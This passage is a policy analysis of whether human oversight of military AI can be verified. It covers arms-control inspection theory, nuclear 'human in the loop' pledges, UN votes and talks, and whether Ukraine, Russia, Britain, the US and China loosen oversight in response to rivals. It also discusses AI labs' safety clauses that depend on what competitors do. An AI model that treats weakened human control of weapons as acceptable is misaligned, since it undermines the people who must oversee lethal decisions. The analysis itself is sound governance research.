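Fujimoto and Benz explain why inspectors cannot simply borrow methods from nuclear arms control. Under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors told apart two types of Soviet missile that looked identical by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do. Researchers are developing methods to explain how neural networks reach their outputs, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

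They suggest that it may be too early for arms control and point to confidence-building measures, which rely on openness rather than agreed limits. For instance, a government could tell its rivals which of its weapons can attack without approval and who may authorise this. The measure would offer little protection against deliberate violations, because a government that meant to cheat would lie, but it would give an honest rival a better basis for judging an accident.

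Any inspection scheme would need an agreement, and none is close. In November 2026, UN talks on autonomous weapons ended with a plan to develop rules by 2028 but no firm commitment to restrain the weapons, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russian opposition weakened the outcome.

### What inspections give away

A country with nothing to hide about its oversight may still refuse inspectors because they would see other things it wants to keep secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control in general. In their model, one state can arm and another watches it. Inspections must reveal enough for the watching state to catch cheating, but not so much that it could use what it learns to attack or out-arm the other, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

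Suppose deterrence requires an 11 percent chance of detection each month. Satellites and spies provide 5 percent, and each drone control station that the army opens to inspectors adds one percentage point, so the army must open at least six. If it could open up to ten without giving the enemy enough information to cripple its drone force, any number from six to ten would work. If it could safely open only four, there would be no agreement, even if both governments wanted one and neither planned to cheat.

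Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the watching state could have as much access as it needed. They therefore think that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why states sign so few agreements.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use the information to overthrow him. The inspections never reassured Washington, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't rely on limits on German arms without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold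 War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

These arms races account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries, so the trade-off is common. Governments also had other reasons to reject agreements, and concern about espionage is a convenient excuse. But the contrast between warships and armies in the 1920s and 1930s is hard to explain by excuses alone.

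A rule on human oversight is close to the worst case for verification. Coe and Vaynman expect more trouble when a capability is small, quick to deploy, similar to permitted ones or located near other secrets. An approval requirement is a setting inside a permitted weapon, and the control station next to it contains information about the army's tactics, crew locations and radio links. Gubrud and Altmann's codes reduce the exposure of these secrets, because a stolen list of hashes is useless. But inspectors would still have to enter the stations, and the army would eventually have to show them some of the videos.

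Two of the model's assumptions also make agreement look easier than it would be here. The model assumes that the watching state never sees false signs of cheating and that it learns immediately when a secret weapons effort succeeds. But a faulty drone can produce a false sign of cheating, and an army that has removed its officers from decisions may fight for months before anyone else is sure of it.

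### Limits that need no inspectors

A limit can hold without inspections if the enemy can see when someone breaks it, or if neither side much wants to break it. Violations of the ban on gas were easy to see, and the ban had the simplicity that Schelling thought such limits need. Few rules about oversight share these advantages. Katzke and Futerman observe that verification has worked where inspectors could easily tell the forbidden technology from civilian technology and where it was not integrated into the economy. They believe a project to build superintelligent AI would meet these conditions. A rule requiring an officer's approval does not, because the same drone can be used with or without that approval.

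Rivals might do better to limit behavior that accompanies missing oversight, such as a drone circling for hours over a populated area or hunting far behind the front. An enemy could often see this behavior even if it couldn't see who had approved the attack. Such limits would miss many violations and forbid some attacks that a careful officer had approved, but each side could check them from its own territory.

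On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check whether the other does so. The pledge may still hold if nuclear launch resembles a stag hunt, in which neither side gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps.

Other nuclear powers have made similar promises, which the Arms Control Association collects in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The list covers seven states but not Israel or North Korea.

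| State | What it has promised or endorsed | What the wording covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A person "in the loop" in all cases (May 2026) | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| France | Human control and involvement (August 2022) | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on use |
| Britain | The same, and "human political control" at all times (2022) | As for France, plus control of the weapons generally |
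| China | Human control (November 2024) | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgment (2026) | "The field of nuclear weapons" |
| India | Human control (February 2026) | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Support for meaningful human control | Decisions on use |

The differences in wording matter because if an AI system wrongly reported an attack and a president then ordered a launch, the president would still have kept the promise that Biden and Xi made. The American, French and British wording is broader, since it mentions the information that leads to the decision. China came closer to this broader wording in a November 2025 white paper, which said that all relevant weapon systems should be under human control. But no one has agreed on what any of these phrases require.

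In 2026, the United States and China do not seem to have built on their joint statement. The Trump administration repeated the American promise in May, in its report for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. As of July, though, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. The association's director, Kimball (2026), noted in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the 2023 draft of an American declaration on military AI contained the nuclear promise, but the current version leaves it out.

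#### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN's first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. It demands human control and oversight of those systems and mentions the promises of human control made by China, the United States, France and Britain. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies on how they will maintain this control and oversight, and to report on them voluntarily.

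Three of the four governments whose promises the resolution mentions voted against it in committee. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions, with the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea among the nine. China did not vote against it and presumably abstained, since Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

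The French, British and American promises already covered most of what the resolution demanded, so these governments were probably objecting to something else. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States complained that a companion resolution on military AI risked leading to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". Unlike a promise alone, publishing policies and reporting on them would also be a small step towards outside scrutiny. In early December 2026, the 75 states that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to keep the weapons under human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend the meeting.

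#### Why governments promise what nobody can check

Leaders lose little by promising not to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. A president who allowed it would give up the greatest power of the office and risk a software fault destroying the country. And because nobody can verify the promise, keeping it exposes no secrets. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, governments should find this promise much easier to make than one that requires inspections.

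For the same reasons, a rival can learn little from the promise. Even a government that planned to automate its launch decisions would want its rival to keep human control, and would sign the same statement to reassure that rival. The promise may have more effect at home. The US Congress has written a version of it into law, which gives officers and officials something to cite if a later administration wants to automate further.

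Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep launch decisions under human control. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching a retaliatory strike if the leadership was dead. By most accounts, a few duty officers in a bunker would have made the final decision, though it is debatable whether that counts as human control. The Soviet Union built the system in secret, and the West learned how it worked only after the Cold War, so American intelligence might not notice a similar system today.

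Kimball proposes a firmer barrier, in which states physically disconnect the AI that supports early warning and launch systems from the authority to launch. Inspectors could verify a physical disconnection more easily than a restriction in software. But they would have to see how launch orders travel, which could show an enemy how to block them. Kimball also suggests regular reports to a group of experts, which would be safer but provide weaker evidence.

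Even a perfect barrier would protect only the president's authority. Kimball warns that software might one day offer a leader a menu of nuclear responses with only minutes to choose, and that people under stress tend to trust the computer. A foreign government could therefore know that a person made the choice without knowing how much thought went into it.

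## Whether armed forces are now loosening oversight because rivals have

In 2026 a British minister and the American president each complained that rivals cared little about human oversight, and each wanted his own forces to be freer to use AI. That sounds like reciprocal erosion, which is the best explanation if three things are true:

1. The rival loosened oversight first, and the other side knew about it.
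2. The people who changed the rule gave the rival's conduct as a reason, preferably in the order or policy itself.
3. Jamming, a shortage of soldiers, cost and similar pressures do not explain the change equally well.

A government's public complaint about a rival is weak evidence that it is responding to that rival. Suppose there is an even chance that it is. If 90 percent of governments responding to a rival would blame it publicly, and 60 percent of those acting for other reasons would too, the complaint raises the chance only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. Internal papers are better evidence because their writers have less need for an excuse. If 60 percent of responding governments would mention the rival in such a paper, but only 15 percent of the others would, finding a mention raises the chance from 50 to 80 percent.

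If a government loosens oversight because it *expects* its rival to do so, nobody will find an earlier move by the rival. The government's own documents then matter even more as evidence, because the only cause to look for is that expectation.

### Ukraine and Russia

On the public record, Ukraine let drones kill people without human approval before Russia did, but hardly anyone knew at the time. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, in which Ukrainian drones in "Terminator mode" reportedly killed Russian soldiers. This is apparently the same attack in which ten drones came down on a field near Bakhmut, and it became public only on 10 June 2026.

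Russia deployed a drone called the V2U in February 2025. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. If the Ukrainian test prompted the V2U, Russian commanders must have learned that nobody approved the attack, which seems unlikely because survivors of a drone attack cannot tell whether anyone approved it. Russian engineers must then have designed and fielded a new drone in about eight months, which would have been very fast.

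The V2U came too late to explain the Ukrainian test, and Ukraine has not formally followed Russia since. Its defence ministry's rules still forbid fully autonomous operation, according to UNITED24 Media. But the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* describes Ukraine's Saker Scout drone as an autonomous weapon that searches for and strikes infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment. Both reports could be right if crews must confirm targets that the software could attack alone. Some crews may also be ignoring the rules.

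It isn't even certain who went first. The Financial Times reports that Russia is thought to strike autonomously with its Lancet drones, although the level of human involvement is unclear. If Lancets were already doing this before mid-2024, Russia went first. A similar dispute has gone on for years over Libya, where a 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones engaging retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

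Jamming explains both sides' behaviour at least as well as imitation does. Just Security notes that the V2U's sensors and software let it operate where radio control is impossible, which is useful to Russia whatever Ukraine's rules are. The two armies constantly react to each other, but mostly to jammers, decoys and numbers of drones. On present evidence, each side is loosening oversight independently. A Ukrainian order that lifted the ban on full autonomy and cited the V2U would be strong evidence against that conclusion.

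### Britain

Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times in May 2026 that there must always be a human in the loop, but that forces needed the ability to take the human out when required, "because our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". This is a plain statement of the reciprocal argument, but Carns was predicting what unnamed adversaries would do, and he insisted that his view was consistent with existing policy.

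Existing policy leaves him a good deal of room. Since 2022 the Ministry of Defence has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2024 Britain told the UN that it neither had nor intended to develop weapons without such involvement, and that no state should develop them. Neither commitment requires a person to approve each attack. International lawyers told the Financial Times that Britain has made no specific commitment to keep people in targeting decisions. One of them, Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, warned that removing people could put heavy pressure on the law governing responsibility and the protection of civilians.

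Some officials want to go further than Carns. In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, obtained slides that describe targeting as "autonomous by default, human by exception". Carns would keep a person in the loop in all but exceptional circumstances, whereas the slides make human involvement the exception. How large a change this would be depends on what "targeting" covers. If it includes the decision to attack, few attacks would have a person in the loop. If it means only finding targets and matching them with weapons, an officer could still approve every strike. The phrase doesn't allude to a rival, so it is better evidence of what officials want than of their reasons.

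The reasons are clearer for the Digital Targeting Web, Britain's main project for faster targeting, which will connect sensors, the people or systems that decide, and weapons. The government announced it in May 2025, pledged more than a billion pounds, and promised a basic version in 2026 and a working one in 2027. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, quotes the people running the project as aiming to sense, decide and act "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries" by 2030. They also want to bring the ministry's scattered computer systems together around a single use. The first aim means being faster than an adversary, which would be just as attractive if Russia kept an officer in every decision, and the second has nothing to do with rivals.

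RUSI also recommends fixing shortages of digital skills in the organisations that design, check and operate the system. A ministry with too few people who understand its targeting software will struggle to oversee it properly, whatever its policy.

British officers have been watching Ukraine closely. In a lecture in December 2025, a senior military official warned that adversaries would probably use autonomous weapons in any conflict, and added that "machines are already hunting humans on the battlefield in Ukraine". But many of those machines belong to Ukraine, Britain's partner, and an army would presumably learn from a partner's success with such weapons even if its enemy had none. When the government began reviewing its regulation of uncrewed and autonomous systems in February 2026, it gave a more general reason, saying that the regulation must be "fit for the current era of threat".

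Carns gave his interview after a drone industry summit in Riga, Latvia. About three weeks earlier, two Ukrainian drones had accidentally hit an oil facility in the country, which is a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed another theory, that the drones were meant for a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly because of jamming. If so, Russian jamming was part of the reason for giving the drones that ability and part of the reason it failed.

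Of the four cases here, Britain comes closest to reciprocal erosion, because a minister cited the rival's expected conduct as a reason to be ready to drop oversight. Carns is unlikely to be alone in this view, since the Financial Times describes a wider debate in NATO about relaxing ethical limits in order to compete. But the case lacks a rule change that officials justify in this way. In October 2026 the government was still telling Parliament that it promoted the "safe, legal and ethical" use of military AI, according to UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026). In the same month, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that a new government had strengthened its ambitions for AI.

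### The United States

On 9 January 2026, the Pentagon issued three memoranda. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes them as setting an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. In the memorandum on AI strategy, Hegseth treated military AI as a race and wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend. This is a response to rivals in a broad sense, but Hegseth was worried about how fast other countries adopt AI, not about whether their officers approve attacks.

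Trump's memorandum of 5 June comes closer than any other American document to the reciprocal argument, because it mentions competitors' disregard for human oversight. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security and, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports, reversed several of that administration's oversight requirements. Its declared goal, however, is "technical overmatch", or staying well ahead of adversaries, which gives the government no reason to stop when its rivals do.

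Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon until early September to update Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomous weapons. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed it, worried by the short deadline and the aim of eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promised that systems in the field would be "robust, steerable, controllable" and that lines of accountability would stay clear. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the Pentagon can shorten its tests and reviews without changing the directive's sentence about human judgment. The order is therefore good evidence that Trump wanted weapons sooner, but weaker evidence that he wanted less human judgment in their use.

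Gallego's letter also gives a reason not to follow rivals. An enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded American weapon into killing American soldiers or a host country's civilians, and the host might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk. If he is right, dropping oversight in response to an enemy could give that enemy a new way to attack. The United States is more exposed to this danger than most countries because it depends on so many foreign bases.

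On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The reported reason was that the Pentagon's system for buying weapons could not keep up with technological change (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Two months later the leaders of Project Agincourt, a Pentagon effort tied to the new command, set near-term deadlines for firming it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A slow purchasing system is a domestic problem that Hegseth would have faced even if China had no drones. A new command doesn't by itself remove anyone from a decision, but it creates officers whose careers depend on autonomous weapons, which may matter more in the long run.

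American practice is hard to check. DefenseScoop notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through its reviews. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no direct official denial. Whiplash, a project to build armed autonomous jet skis, might eventually qualify as one. Some American-made drones can do more on their own than their users allow. Anduril's Altius can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to make the final decision to attack. A rival that judged American policy by what the Altius can do would overestimate how much oversight had declined.

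#### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use, the standard that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January strategy had set for AI suppliers. When the talks failed, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

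The two sides disagreed less about autonomous weapons than this suggests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, but accepted that the weapons might one day be critical to national defence. A Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want weapons that operated without human involvement. The department mainly objected to a supplier deciding what the armed forces could lawfully do. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, did cite a rival, telling CBS News that the military had to be prepared for what China was doing. Like Carns, he based his argument on a forecast about an adversary, and he made it during a contract dispute, when he had a strong incentive to do so.

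Trump's June memorandum bars commercial vendors from disabling systems that the military depends on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The government thereby removed one obstacle to dropping oversight, a company's power to refuse, because of a quarrel with an American company. The memorandum did not remove every check, since it also requires tests of AI systems for security and reliability, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*.

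AI companies have made some of their safety rules depend on what competitors do. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic's policy in 2025 had a similar clause, reasoning that if a competitor had already created the danger, Anthropic would add little to it. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. These clauses work much like the reservations to the Geneva Protocol, which released a government from its promise once an enemy used gas. OpenAI's version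 would leave better evidence than most military decisions do, since the competitor's release would come first and OpenAI would have to announce its response. But each company judges for itself whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable, and one company could use another's adjustment to justify its own. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training models unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, partly because competitors were pressing ahead. That is a fairly clear case of reciprocal erosion, although it concerns the development of AI and not its use in war.

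### China

China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, but not a ban on developing them. Its 2022 working paper defines unacceptable weapons as those that are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon apparently needs all five features to qualify, so a drone that chooses its own targets but can be stopped would fall outside the definition. Hardly any army would want a drone it could never stop, so China can support this ban while giving up almost nothing.

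China's programmes point towards weapons that one person could not closely supervise. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that a single soldier could control a swarm of more than 200 drones. If every drone found a target, reviewing each one for half a minute would take the soldier more than 100 minutes. But the soldier might set only the swarm's overall task, or the drones might be scouts. In 2025 the state arms maker Norinco showed a vehicle that uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and can drive itself on combat-support missions, a much more limited task than choosing whom to kill.

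China explains such programmes by saying that it is behind. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government wrote that the Chinese military still lagged far behind the world's leading armed forces and risked being surprised by new technology. It clearly had the United States in mind, but it was worried about American technology and would have been just as worried if American officers had approved every shot. In its November 2025 white paper, China supported human control. A sceptic can dismiss that support as diplomacy, but it is at least not an official claim that China must drop oversight because others have.

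Nobody can compare the timing of Chinese and American decisions either, because there is no known date on which China loosened a rule. On the available record, China has been building more autonomous systems under a position that never restricted it much. That looks more like independent development than reciprocal erosion, though the Chinese military's secrecy makes this judgment tentative. American officials who justify their own choices by China's lack of oversight are inferring that lack from its weapons and political system, much as Work did in 2016.

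### The talks at the United Nations

Governments that feared having to follow a rival in loosening oversight could seek a rule that bound them both. Governments have discussed such a rule for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

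In September 2026, a group of governmental experts finished its report, which includes the agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon. Løvold (2026) says in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the two countries heavily watered the report down. The Ukrainian news agency УНН reports in *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* that the changes removed a requirement that a person check the target before a strike. That requirement was the closest thing in the draft to a common standard of human oversight.

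The convention's members then met in Geneva on 16 November to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Brazil, Mexico and 44 other states had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year, Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports, citing The Guardian. Britain did not join them. Russia held up the opening day with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

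Løvold followed the text as it changed over the last days. He plainly wanted a treaty, but the successive wordings speak for themselves.

| Stage of the talks | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
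| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The conference adopted the last of these on 21 November. States will work on an instrument, but they have not agreed that it will be a treaty or that it will prohibit anything. The new work also requires consensus, so the United States and Russia can each block it again.

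#### What the two sides argued

The United States prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with the existing laws of war. Russia has argued for years that existing law covers these weapons. In Geneva, its head of delegation reportedly added that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Neither government told the conference that it needed freedom to act because the other had dropped oversight, although Trump had written something similar in June.

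The states that want a treaty have also used the logic of reciprocal erosion. In a resolution of December 2023, the UN General Assembly expressed concern that autonomous weapons might start an arms race, lower the threshold for conflict and spread to armed groups. Other reasons for a treaty are unrelated to arms races. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and any system whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Türk also urged states to act "before it is too late". Pakistan said the decision would make or break the convention's credibility.

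Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. The International Committee of the Red Cross counted just over 70 that supported starting negotiations, presumably because it is easier to favour a treaty than to agree to a timetable for one. Under consensus rules, even a few opponents can block a treaty. If twelve sceptical governments each had an 80 percent chance of accepting a text, and decided independently, all twelve would accept it about 7 percent of the time.

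The American and Russian position, like the refusals to sign the 2026 declaration on military AI, fits deadlock but could also fit a prisoner's dilemma. A government in a prisoner's dilemma would have some reason to keep talking, if only to find out what inspections the other would accept, so Russia's objection to the word "negotiate" suggests deadlock. American preferences are harder to infer. Russia's refusal was enough to stop a treaty, so the United States never had to show whether it would have blocked one alone.

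Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the convention. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions took that route in 1997 and 2008, and got treaties that the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would commit its members to human oversight while leaving out the rivals they most fear. Those members would need a reason to keep their officers involved in decisions even when an enemy had removed its own.
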